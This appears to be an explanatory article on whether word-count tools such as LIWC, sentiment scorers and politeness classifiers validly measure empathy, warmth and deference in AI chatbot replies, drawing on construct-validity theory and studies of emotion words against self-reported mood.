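# Validity of Word-Count and Tone-Classifier Scores for Measuring Empathy, Warmth and Deference in AI Models

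## How word counts and tone classifiers score a reply

People who build, study and use AI chatbots often talk about a model as though it had a character, describing it as warm, cold, too quick to give way to users or prone to lecturing them. *Model character* means the stable dispositions, such as empathy or deference, that people attribute to an AI model based on its outputs. Those outputs are mostly text, and researchers had been scoring text by computer for decades before chatbots arrived (the General Inquirer, an early text-scoring program, dates from the 1960s). Anyone who wanted to score a model's warmth could therefore use an existing tool.

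Some of these tools score a text by counting how many of its words appear in a *dictionary*, or lexicon, which is a fixed list of words sorted into categories. The best known is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Other tools are classifiers, which are models that have learned from labelled examples to estimate how positive or polite a text sounds.

Automatic scoring is attractive mainly because it saves labor. If a developer compares two versions of a model on 5,000 replies, three human raters who spend a minute on each reply need 250 hours. A word counter takes minutes on a laptop and always gives the same text the same score. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, Hunter and Grant searched Google Scholar for research with the word-count program LIWC and got 27,000 hits. They also found that direct evaluations of the program came almost exclusively from its originators and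 proponents, and stayed close to the settings in which it was first developed.

Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, collected 3,652 replies to people facing online harassment, written by lay people, licensed mental health professionals and four language models. Alongside other measures, they ran LIWC on the replies and interpreted the models' more positive emotional tone as a reflection of emotional validation, one of their three signals of empathic listening. *You've Changed* (2025) uses LIWC scores as features for detecting whether someone has modified a model that outsiders can reach only through its replies. Detection requires only that the scores change when the model does, which is a much weaker requirement than that they measure empathy.

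### Counting words with LIWC

LIWC came out of research on writing and health. In the 1980s the psychologist James Pennebaker ran studies in which people wrote for 15 minutes a day, over three or four days, about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a traumatic or stressful event. Their health tended to improve, and several laboratories looked for what in the writing might explain this. One way was to count words by category. The program was therefore first used on personal writing by people describing their own lives, and its scores were meant to measure something about the writer.

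The dictionary has grown with each version. It held almost 4,500 words and word stems in 2007, according to LIWC, and about 6,400 items in the version that *You've Changed* describes. The current version, LIWC-22, has more than 12,000 entries, including phrases and emoticons, and sorts them into over 100 categories.

The procedure itself is simple. Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues (2015), in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015*, set it out for the previous version, and the core has not changed:

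1. The program takes the first word of the text, the target word, and looks it up in the dictionary.
2. If it finds a match, it adds one to the count of every category that lists the word.
3. It moves to the next word and repeats until the text ends.
4. It divides each category's count by the total number of words and multiplies by 100.

As a formula:

category score = 100 × matches ÷ total words

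LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words and 10 affiliation words, which scores 5.0 for positive emotion and 1.0 for affiliation.

A single word can count toward several LIWC categories. The LIWC-22 manual gives the example of "cried", which counts toward ten, including sadness, negative emotion and verbs, up from five in 2007. This is partly because many categories are nested. Every anger word also counts as a negative emotion word, and every negative emotion word also counts as an emotion word. In a 200-word reply, one "cried" adds half a percentage point to each of ten scores. When several LIWC categories rise together, readers should check whether the same few words caused all the increases.

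The developers used both human judges and statistics to build the word lists. For grammatical categories such as articles, they could follow standard linguistic definitions. For psychological categories, they collected candidate words and had judges decide whether each belonged. They then checked the remaining words against large collections of real text to find any that were rarely used or whose frequency didn't rise and fall with the rest of their category, and the judges reviewed the doubtful cases.

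Manuals for word lists usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which treats each word on a list like an item on a questionnaire. Alpha is high when texts that use one of the words also tend to use the others. Word lists score poorly on it because, as the manuals explain, a writer who has said "sad" once usually moves on, while a questionnaire can ask about sadness in ten ways. The LIWC-22 manual therefore also reports a second figure, based only on whether each word appears in a text at all, which tends to be higher.

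Claims about character depend more on a different kind of reliability, which is whether one author gets similar scores on two occasions. Studies report this as a correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for, so an *r* of .20 corresponds to 4 percent.

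In *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014) compared two admissions essays from each of 25,975 students at a large American university. They measured how often each student used function words, the small grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. Students' rates in one essay correlated with their rates in the other at between .22 and .40, with an average of .28. The two essays were on different topics, which presumably lowered the correlations somewhat, but a chatbot's replies are on different topics too. A single text of 500 or 600 words is weak evidence of its author's habits, even for the words that topic should affect least.

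LIWC-22 has no category for empathy, warmth or deference, so analysts use related ones. For warmth and empathy, they can use positive emotion, prosocial words ("help", "care") or affiliation, a list of over 350 entries that includes "community" and "together". The nearest candidates for deference are politeness words ("please"), tentative words ("perhaps") and the balance of pronouns. Users can also load their own dictionary. In each case, the analyst decides which words represent the trait, and the program does not check that decision.

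In their guide, LIWC's developers call it "a relatively crude instrument" and give the example of "mad", which the program counts as anger even in "he's mad for her". They argue that a writer who really is happy will probably use several positive words and few other angry ones, so one miscounted "mad" has little effect on the overall result. This is reasonable for long texts, but the developers consider a text of 10,000 words far more reliable than one of 100, and advise some scepticism below 25 to 50 words. Many chatbot replies are near the bottom of that range. In a 40-word reply, a single miscounted word changes a category's score by 2.5 percentage points.

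### The four summary variables

Studies of language models often report LIWC's four summary variables (Analytical Thinking, Clout, Authenticity and Emotional Tone) instead of its individual categories. LIWC combines several categories into each variable, standardises the result and converts it to a percentile between 1 and 99, using the area under a normal curve. The score is therefore not a percentage of words. A score of 50 is average for the comparison texts, and a score of 84 is about one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above that average. Equal differences in percentile don't represent equal differences in language. An increase from 50 to 60 is a quarter of a standard deviation, while an increase from 89 to 99 is more than one.

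**Analytical Thinking** is the composite with the most open recipe. Pennebaker and colleagues found that eight kinds of function word varied along one dimension in the admissions essays, and they published a simple index for it:

index = 30 + articles + prepositions − personal pronouns − impersonal pronouns − auxiliary verbs − conjunctions − adverbs − negations

Each term is a percentage of total words, except the 30, which keeps the result positive. With the average rates in the essays, the sum is 30 + 6.83 + 14.71 − 10.88 − 5.03 − 8.25 − 6.41 − 3.90 − 1.04 = 16.03. Formal, categorical writing tends to score higher than personal stories. The index had a real but weak correlation with students' college grades, about .2 in each of four years.

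Readers tend to find language low in Analytical Thinking less cold and more friendly, according to LIWC. Bergner and colleagues found that the language models scored higher on Analytical Thinking than either human group. They took this as support for perspective-taking, reasoning that analytical language helps a writer set out the details of a situation, though they grant that it is not a direct measure. Both readings are defensible, so the same score can count towards a model's empathy and against its warmth.

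**Clout** is the summary variable closest to deference, but it runs in the opposite direction. It represents the relative status, confidence or leadership that people display when they write or talk, and its developers derived it from studies of people interacting. Pronouns account for much of the score. *Trump's Simple, Confident Language Has Strong Historical Roots* (UT Austin News, 2019), which describes research on presidential language since 1789, links heavy use of "you" and "we" to higher status or confidence, and of "I" and "me" to lower. A reply that addresses the user as "you" throughout will tend to score higher on Clout, even if it concedes every point the user makes.

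**Authenticity** began as a measure of honesty, but its meaning has changed. *You've Changed* reports that the score was based on five studies in which people told the truth or lied. Three concerned attitudes to abortion, one concerned feelings about friends, and one involved a mock crime. Truthful speakers used more "I" and more present-tense verbs, while evasive speakers used more "he" and "she" and more words like "should" and "could". LIWC's developers have since concluded that the score has less to do with deception than with self-monitoring. They say that prepared speeches score low and unguarded talk between close friends scores high. Bergner and colleagues instead treat the score as a signal of emotional resonance.

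**Emotional Tone** combines positive and negative tone words into one score, and values below 50 suggest a more negative text. The measure goes back to an analysis of about 1,000 online diaries from the weeks around September 11, 2001. In *Empathy on Demand*, language models differ more from human writers on Tone than on any other variable. The models averaged 76.67 and the lay writers 25.58. Researchers usually express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between texts. Here *d* = 1.85, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 28 points.

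The exact algorithms are proprietary. LIWC refers users who want to compute the variables themselves to the research articles behind them. For Analytical Thinking, an outsider can use those articles to compute the index above but can't convert it to a percentile, because the published formula doesn't include the mean and standard deviation of LIWC's comparison texts. For the other three variables, an outsider knows whether each main component raises or lowers the score but not its current weight, so an analyst whose model gains eight points of Clout can't determine which words caused the increase.

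LIWC returns no summary score when a text holds too little information (the developers' example is "Stop."), so an analysis of short replies can lose some of its data. LIWC's *Release Notes* also list a fix for a bug that had made summary scores depend on which dictionary categories the user had selected, so the same text could get different scores on two machines. Studies that report these scores should therefore also report the software version.

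### Sentiment and politeness tools

A sentiment tool scores how positive or negative a text is. The simplest ones are dictionaries with weights. VADER, which Clayton Hutto and Eric Gilbert published in 2014 for use on social media, is the standard example. Human raters gave each of its roughly 7,500 entries a value from −4 to +4, and a handful of rules then adjust those values in context. "Good" is worth 1.9. An intensifier such as "very" adds 0.293, and a nearby "not" multiplies the value by −0.74. Other rules deal with capitals, exclamation marks and the word "but". The program adds up the adjusted values and squeezes the sum *x* into the range from −1 to 1:

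compound score = *x* ÷ √(*x*² + 15)

So "good" alone scores 1.9 ÷ √18.61 = 0.44, "very good" scores 0.49 and "not good" scores −0.34. VADER therefore accounts for negation, which LIWC's plain counts mostly do not. But VADER adds up word scores where LIWC averages, so points accumulate in long texts. Five words worth 2.5 each give 12.5 ÷ √171.25 = 0.96, and a chatbot reply of several paragraphs with a friendly opening and an encouraging close can easily contain five such words. Two replies that differ a lot in tone may then both score close to 1.

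A trained sentiment classifier learns from labelled examples instead of using a hand-written word list. Its developers start with thousands of texts, often product reviews or social media posts, that people have labelled positive, negative or perhaps neutral. The model turns each text into numbers and outputs a probability for each label. When the prediction disagrees with the human label, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error, and it repeats this across the whole collection many times. The developers can then give the model a new text and get, for example, a 0.93 probability of "positive". Because the model processes whole sentences, it has some chance of classifying "mad for her" correctly, but the words behind a score are harder to identify than with a list. The 0.93 is the model's estimate of how likely the text is to belong with the positive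 examples. It is easy to misread as a measure of how positive the text is, but a mildly pleasant sentence can score 0.93 as well as an ecstatic one.

Politeness classifiers are built the same way, but with different labels. Raters judge how polite messages sound; in the best-known case, these were requests between users of Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. A model then learns which features, such as thanks, apologies, hedges and indirect phrasing, go with high ratings, and estimates how polite similar raters would find a new text. Newer scores don't use labels. SocioT Warmth, for instance, uses a small language model to compare how probable a text is if a friend said it and if a stranger did.

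### Three replies scored by hand

The toy example below applies LIWC's counting rule to a caring reply, but its word lists are invented and very short.

- Positive words: amazing, exciting, glad, great, happy, love, wonderful
- Negative words: afraid, awful, hurt, sad, worried

The toy tone score is the percentage of positive words minus the percentage of negative words. Suppose a user writes that their father went into hospital on Tuesday, that they have not slept for three nights, and that they don't know how to tell their boss they will miss a deadline.

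The first reply is "Three nights without sleep while your father is in hospital is a lot to carry. The deadline needs one short email, and I can draft it with you now. Who is with him tonight, and when did you last eat?" None of its 40 words is on either list of emotion words, so its tone score is 0 − 0 = 0.

The second reply is cheerful but doesn't address the problem: "What a wonderful week to be working on something so exciting! I love a great deadline, and yours is only days away. Happy writing today!" Five of its 25 words are on the positive list, so it scores 100 × 5 ÷ 25 = 20.

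A third reply offers sympathy: "I am sad to read about your father, and I would be worried too. How are you coping right now?" Two of its 20 words are on the negative list, so it scores 0 − 10 = −10.

The last column of the table gives a crude pronoun score loosely based on Clout. The score is the percentage of words that are "you", "your" or "yours" minus the percentage that are "I", "me" or "my".

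| Reply | Words | Positive | Negative | Toy tone | Toy pronoun score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, ignores the problem | 25 | 5 (20%) | 0 | +20 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Caring, no emotion words | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 − 2.5 = +5 |
| Openly sympathetic | 20 | 0 | 2 (10%) | −10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

The reply that ignores the hospital ranks first on tone, and the one that shares the user's distress ranks last. The caring reply ranks first on the pronoun score because it uses "you" and "your" three times and "I" once, which has little to do with care.

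A longer word list would change the scores and might detect something in the first reply, but it is hard to choose which words to add. That reply shows care by noticing three nights without sleep and asking about food, and the relevant words are "sleep", "carry", "email" and "eat". Adding "eat" to a list of caring words would give this reply some credit, but it would also give credit to any recipe that uses the word.

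## What a score must show to measure empathy, warmth or deference

Whether "eat" belongs on a list of caring words depends more on how the resulting score performs than on whether the word seems caring. People came to trust mercury thermometers in a similar way. They first judged temperature by touch, and noticed that mercury expanded near things that felt hot. Mercury then gave steadier readings than touch, and physicists eventually explained why. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses this history to argue that a measure can become more trustworthy than the judgements first used to support it. A word count could in principle do the same, but only if researchers collected comparable evidence for it.

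### Construct validity

A *construct* is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or warmth. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that attribute. An employer can check a typing test against typing speed on the job. Anxiety has no such direct measure, so a psychologist has to work out what else should be true if a test measures anxiety, and then check whether it is true.

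Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations a *nomological network*, made up of laws that connect constructs to each other and to things people can observe.

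They criticize test makers who offer a plausible story instead: "Rationalization is not construct validation." So far, Bergner and colleagues have offered only such a story for treating Analytical Thinking as a sign of perspective-taking.

By 1955, many studies had scored empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis that year showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general. For instance, a judge who guesses the most common answers can get many of them right without noticing anything about the individual. Similarly, a chatbot could score well on a warmth word list by opening every reply with the same sympathetic sentence, whatever the user has said.

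Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and show how to put rough limits on it. If a warmth score correlates .40 with reply length, and the analyst's definition of warmth has nothing to do with length, then at least .40² = 16 percent of the score's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the score also correlates .60 with an imperfect but relevant sign of warmth, that suggests a lower limit of .60² = 36 percent on the share that reflects warmth. That share would then lie somewhere between 36 and 84 percent. This range is wide, but it is more informative than calling the score "validated".

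*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a simpler and stricter condition. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. On this view, a correlation between the score and other measures is at best indirect evidence, and researchers should study the process that connects the attribute to the score. This matters for chatbots because training can add friendly phrases without changing how a model treats a user in trouble. The score then rises without any increase in care, even if the two were correlated in every model tested before. The causal condition is therefore safer for any score that a developer might also train on.

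### What the three words mean

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this theory into debates about computer systems. They argue that many disputes over how to calculate fairness are really disputes about what fairness is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to generative AI. They recommend that evaluators start with everything people mean by a concept, narrow it to an explicit definition with observable signs, build an instrument for those signs, and then measure. In their view, machine learning researchers often build the instrument without first defining the concept.

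*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Analysts who use LIWC can skip the definition even more easily than benchmark developers can, because its categories already have names.

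Psychologists usually divide empathy into three parts, which *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes as sharing another person's feelings, taking their perspective and wanting to help them. *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines clinical empathy as understanding a patient's pain, communicating that understanding and intending to help. Anyone who considers shared feeling essential will probably conclude that a language model can't have empathy, whatever its score. *The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says that chatbots "display" empathy, because "express" would imply something inside that needs to get out. An analyst who reports an empathy score should specify which of these parts it is meant to cover, because the same evidence may persuade one reader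 but not another who defines empathy differently.

Standard clinical scales, such as the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, were made for human interactions, and Luo and colleagues consider it problematic to apply them directly to model text.

Warmth has a more settled meaning, which comes from the stereotype content model. Susan Fiske and other social psychologists developed this model, in which people judge others on two dimensions: whether they mean well (warmth) and whether they can act on their intentions (competence). Warmth includes trustworthiness as well as friendliness, and a list of cheerful words covers only friendliness. Warmth is also an impression that an observer forms, so a person can seem warm without having empathy, or have empathy without seeming warm. A surgeon, for example, may understand exactly what frightens a patient and still come across as cold.

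Deference means yielding to another person's wishes, status or claims, while courtesy is a matter of manner. If a user insists that 17 × 6 is 112, the reply "I'm sorry, but I think it's 102" is courteous but doesn't yield, whereas "Fine, 112" yields with little courtesy. A list of politeness words would score the first reply as more deferential, which is wrong. A better list won't solve this, because whether a reply yields depends on what the user wanted or claimed, and a tool that processes only the reply lacks that information.

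### Three claims that one score might support

Suppose 6 percent of the words in Model A's replies are on a list of positive words, compared with 4 percent for Model B. A developer could take this to mean that A uses more of the listed words, that readers find A warmer, or that A is disposed to act with more care, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim about words, that A uses more words from the list, needs little more than a working program and a fair sample of replies. Saying that A expresses more positive emotion also assumes that the program has coded the words correctly. Hunter and Grant checked LIWC's codings by hand in a small sample of posts from eight users. In the worst cases, only 49.6 percent of the words that LIWC had assigned to a category belonged there, and LIWC had found only 41.7 percent of the words that did belong.

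To claim that readers find A warmer, the developer needs ratings from readers. These readers should resemble the people who will use the model, see the user's message along with the reply, and agree with each other enough for an average rating to be meaningful. Their ratings can also depend on who they think wrote the reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several experiments in which people rated replies as less empathic when told that an AI had written them. A word count can't detect this effect because the label doesn't change the text.

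A claim about a model's disposition needs evidence of how the model behaves across many situations, especially those where a caring reply would differ from one that is only pleasantly worded. Cuadra and colleagues describe Zo, a Microsoft chatbot designed to talk like a teenage girl. When a user wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the user added "for being Muslim", Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. A tester who tried only the shorter message would have recorded a caring reply, and the score for that reply might have been accurate, but it would have been a mistake to generalise from it to Zo's character.

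### When errors cancel and when they don't

Critics of word lists usually begin with single words that the lists misread, such as "happy" in "I'm not happy about this" and "great" in "a great deal of pain". Irony can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence ("Wonderful, another deadline"). Context outside the reply can matter just as much. "You should be proud of yourself" is kind to someone who has just graduated, but would be alarming if they had just stopped taking their heart medication. A sentence can also express care when none of its individual words does, as in "Who is with him tonight?"

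Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, accept that counting words is simple and scalable but warn that it often gives false signals because words change meaning with context. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) compared exact word matching with a method based on similarity of meaning and found that exact matching often fails when people express a feeling indirectly or in fragments. Trained classifiers avoid some of these mistakes, but if they process only the reply, they have the same problem with the heart medication.

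Defenders of word counts, including LIWC's developers, answer that such mistakes average out over enough text. This is a sound argument for one kind of error. Jacobs and Wallach explain it with the example of measuring someone's height with a ruler:

measurement = true height + error

If errors in measuring someone's height are random, some readings are too high and others too low, and the average of many readings approaches the true height. But on dating sites, men and women both exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles still overstates the difference between the sexes. *Random* error makes a score less reliable, while *systematic* error, which consistently goes in one direction, makes it less valid.

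Suppose a careful human reader, counting only the words that convey the replier's own attitude, would give Model A a tone score of 5 and Model B a score of 4. The program makes random errors of one or two points on each reply. Model A also tends to restate the user's problem before answering ("You're scared and exhausted"). The program counts the user's distress as part of A's tone, which lowers A's score by three points each time.

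| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Random errors on four replies | +2, −2, +1, −1 | −1, +2, −2, +1 | |
| Average with random errors only | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Systematic error on every reply | −3 | 0 | |
| Average that the program reports | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The random errors cancel but the three-point error remains, so the program ranks the models in the wrong order. A larger sample makes this wrong result more statistically significant. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance variation from sample to sample) is 2 × √(2 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of replies per model. With 100 replies each, that is about 0.28, so the false difference of −2 is about seven standard errors from zero. If both models had restated the user's problem equally often, both scores would have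 been three points too low and the program would have ranked the models correctly.

Such habits differ between groups of writers. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that six language models paraphrased the support-seeker in 95 to 100 percent of their replies. Reddit users who answered the same kinds of posts paraphrased less, but 68.2 percent of them shared an experience or feeling of their own. The three models in the first of the two studies never did. Paraphrases tend to repeat the other person's emotion words, and stories about oneself raise the count of "I". Comparisons between human and machine replies can therefore contain errors that a larger sample would not remove, whether or not the same words carry the same meaning in machine text.

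Errors like this have also done harm outside language measurement. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one system, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black.

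### The multitrait-multimethod table

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a way to test whether a score reflects the intended construct or only the method used to measure it. The test requires two kinds of evidence. *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same construct, preferably ones that use very different methods. *Discriminant validity* is independence from things the score isn't meant to measure. To test both, a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates every score with every other.

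The blank table below does this for empathy (E), warmth (W) and deference (D). The methods are a word list, human ratings and a behavioural test. For empathy, the behavioural test might check whether the model picks up a problem that the user only hints at. For deference, it might check whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Warmth is an impression, so its test has to measure what users do, such as whether they confide in the model.

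| | E list | W list | D list | E rating | W rating | D rating | E test | W test | D test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E list** | R | | | | | | | | |
| **W list** | M | R | | | | | | | |
| **D list** | M | M | R | | | | | | |
| **E rating** | V | o | o | R | | | | | |
| **W rating** | o | V | o | M | R | | | | |
| **D rating** | o | o | V | M | M | R | | | |
| **E test** | V | o | o | V | o | o | R | | |
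| **W test** | o | V | o | o | V | o | M | R | |
| **D test** | o | o | V | o | o | V | M | M | R |

Each letter marks the kind of correlation that belongs in the cell:

- R: the same trait measured twice by the same method, which gives the reliability.
- V: the same trait measured by two different methods.
- M: two different traits measured by the same method.
- o: two different traits measured by two different methods.

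Campbell and Fiske read the table in four steps. First, the V values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Second, each V should be higher than the o values in its row and column within the same block (the nine cells comparing two methods). Third, it should be higher than the M values involving the same trait. Fourth, the traits should relate to each other in a similar pattern whatever the method. If empathy and warmth correlate more strongly with each other than with deference in the ratings, they should do the same in the word-list scores.

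Suppose the word-list score for deference correlates .15 with the behavioural test of deference but .60 with the word-list score for warmth. The most likely explanation is that both word-list scores rise with generally pleasant vocabulary.

To support a claim about models, the researcher should compute these correlations across models, using one average per model, because two measures can rank replies similarly for warmth but rank models differently. This takes many models, since with only five, a correlation must exceed about .88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

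Real tables often show weak evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 on schoolchildren, whose courtesy, honesty and other traits researchers had measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The two measures of courtesy correlated at only .13. The word-association score for courtesy correlated slightly more strongly with classmates' ratings of honesty, at .14. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, which suggests that the children were mostly recording a general opinion of each other.

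Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, built a modern version with 26 traits and 5,001 Reddit posts. One method started from a dictionary tool similar to LIWC and the other from patterns that a language model had extracted. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at .06 on average, even though GPT-4o filled in the final questionnaires for both, which should have helped them to agree. Harry and colleagues attribute the low figure to differences in calibration, but a correlation is unaffected when one method scores higher or on a wider scale than the other. They also point out that the two methods' profiles of a given post, across all 26 traits, correlated at .71. But profiles can match well just because some traits get higher scores than others in nearly every post, which is close to the flaw in the empathy tests of the 1950s.

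Method effects are common in AI evaluation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Sharing a score format (multiple choice, exact match or grading by a language model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Some benchmarks did separate neighbouring concepts, however. Tests of over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, were designed to catch a failure that ordinary refusal tests miss, and the two sets of tests ranked models in nearly opposite orders. To separate deference from courtesy, a developer could likewise include test items on which the right reply is polite but doesn't give way.

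## Word counts tested against people's feelings and readers' judgements

Psychologists have filled in parts of such a table for human writing and speech, mostly for emotion. Emotion should be the easiest thing for a word list to measure, because LIWC has categories named after it, people often state their feelings in plain words, and researchers can ask them how they felt. If counts of happy and sad words measure happiness and sadness poorly, an analyst needs strong separate evidence before using word counts to measure empathy or warmth, which people express less directly in words.

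### Funerals and comedies

LIWC's emotion counts have done well in the simplest kind of test, where researchers know in advance which texts should be sad. Kahn, Tobin and colleagues (2007) ran three such experiments in *Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count*. Researchers were already using the counts to measure expressed emotion, but Kahn and colleagues pointed out that nobody had examined the counts' construct validity for that purpose.

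In the first experiment, participants wrote about sad or amusing memories. In the second, they responded to film clips meant to make them sad or amused. The third also used films. The word counts differed in the expected directions in all three experiments, and Kahn and colleagues concluded that LIWC appears to be a valid way to measure the verbal expression of emotion.

The third experiment also tested whether people who felt more used more emotion words. Sun, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) list the results in *The Language of Well-Being*. After a comedy, participants who used more positive words reported more amusement, but not a more positive mood in general. After a funeral scene, the use of negative words was not significantly related to sadness or negative mood. With only 66 participants, a correlation had to exceed about .24 to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a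 weak relation.

Topic probably explains why the counts passed one test and mostly failed the other. People describing a funeral use words like "cry" and "loss" whether or not the scene moved them, so the counts can distinguish talk about a funeral from talk about a comedy without identifying who was upset. Similarly, a chatbot answering a message about a death will use more negative words because of the subject, however well or badly it treats the user.

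### Facebook posts and the moods of the people who wrote them

Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into...*, ran the harder test on a much larger scale. They combined four studies of young adults that used experience sampling, in which researchers ask people repeatedly during the day how they feel. The studies ran for 6 to 14 days each between 2011 and 2014, in the United States and the Netherlands. The deposited data cover 311 people and include their mood reports and the Facebook posts they wrote in the same period.

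This design lets researchers test whether people's feelings predict the emotion words in their later posts, and whether those words predict how people feel afterwards. Kross and colleagues found no link in either direction between the emotion words and people's reports of how they felt.

This result alone would be hard to interpret. People may be bad at reporting their feelings. They may hide their feelings on Facebook, where relatives and colleagues can see their posts. Or their posts may express those feelings in ways the dictionary doesn't detect.

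Kross and colleagues also had human judges rate how emotional the same posts were, and in every analysis these ratings predicted how the writers felt. The self-reports were therefore not just noise, and the posts contained information about the writers' moods that the dictionary missed.

An invented post shows how this can happen: "Fourth interview, still no call. Cereal for dinner again, lol." Most readers would guess that the writer is discouraged and making light of it. LIWC's 2015 dictionary lists "lol" as a positive emotion word and probably has no other word from the post on either emotion list, so the post scores as positive, with one positive word in ten and no negative ones.

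Kross and colleagues ran simulations to test whether a link too faint to detect in 311 people would emerge from the millions of posts that large studies use. Significant relations between emotion words and reported feelings emerged as the number of observations grew, but in three of the six models the relation ran in the wrong direction.

Significance is easy to get at that scale. With *n* independent observations, a correlation is significant at the 5 percent level once it exceeds about 2 ÷ √*n*, which is .11 for 311 observations, .02 for 10,000 and .002 for a million. Almost anything that affects word choice, such as the day of the week, can produce a correlation of .002, so a significant result from a million posts is very weak evidence that the words measure mood. The direction of the correlation is more informative, and here it was wrong half the time.

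The study covers only young adults writing on Facebook more than ten years ago, for people they knew. A rating can also predict mood consistently without predicting it strongly. Stavrova (2020) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which readers judged a writer's personality from text with only small to moderate accuracy. Human readers are an imperfect standard for what a text conveys, but in this study they were clearly better than the dictionary.

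### Thirty seconds of speech at a time

Posts are public and people can edit them, so everyday talk might show mood more openly. Sun and colleagues had students at Washington University in St. Louis wear a small recorder for a week. It captured 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes from 7 a.m. to 2 a.m., and the students couldn't tell when it was recording. Four times a day, they reported how much positive and negative emotion they had felt in the past hour.

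Research assistants transcribed the speech, and Sun and colleagues ran it through LIWC. They matched each mood report with the speech from the three hours around it, an average of 177 words. This gave 1,579 observations from 185 people. They tested whether a student used more happy words than usual when they felt happier than usual.

Sun and colleagues found almost no relation between people's use of emotion words and the emotions they felt. On a standardised scale that reads much like a correlation, the relation was 0.00 for positive words and positive emotion (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.05) and 0.01 for negative words and negative emotion (−0.05 to 0.07). The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a relation of about 0.12. The results stayed near zero when Sun and colleagues changed the minimum amount of text, the time window and several other choices.

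As a third measure, they had other assistants listen to the recordings and rate the speaker's emotions without knowing what the speaker had reported. These ratings correlated with the students' own reports at 0.37 for positive emotion and 0.16 for negative emotion. This shows that the self-reports contained some real information, but not that the dictionary missed something in the words, because the listeners could also hear laughter, sighs and tone of voice. Kross and colleagues' judges rated written posts, so their study is better evidence against the dictionary.

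Students who had spoken more words than usual also tended to feel better than usual (0.20), and no category of words was as closely related to good mood. LIWC's category scores are percentages, so they don't show how much someone talked. Words about other people, such as "you", "we" and "they", had a weaker relation with good mood (0.10). Both results may simply reflect being with others, since people tend to be happier in company.

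Sun and colleagues also compared people with each other, using everything recorded from each of 248 students over the week, about 2,500 words per person. The correlations were still close to zero, at .02 for positive emotion and −.03 for negative emotion. The listeners also did poorly (.13 and .11), which suggests that it is hard to tell from a week of short recordings who is generally happy, whatever the method. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence against LIWC than the comparison over time.

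### Diaries, and the better record of negative words

Diaries should suit LIWC better, because diarists describe their own lives. Tov, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Well-Being via Computerized Content Analysis of Brief Diary Entries*, asked 206 students in Singapore to write down one good and one bad event every night for three weeks and to rate their emotions that day. In a second study, they asked 139 students for the same kind of entry twice a week for eight weeks.

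In the first study, students who used more positive emotion words also reported more positive emotion, with a correlation of .19. Use of negative emotion words correlated .32 with both sadness and anger and .28 with depression, but only .09 with stress. These are some of the best results LIWC's emotion categories have had against self-report, even though each student wrote only about 345 words in total, including about eight negative emotion words.

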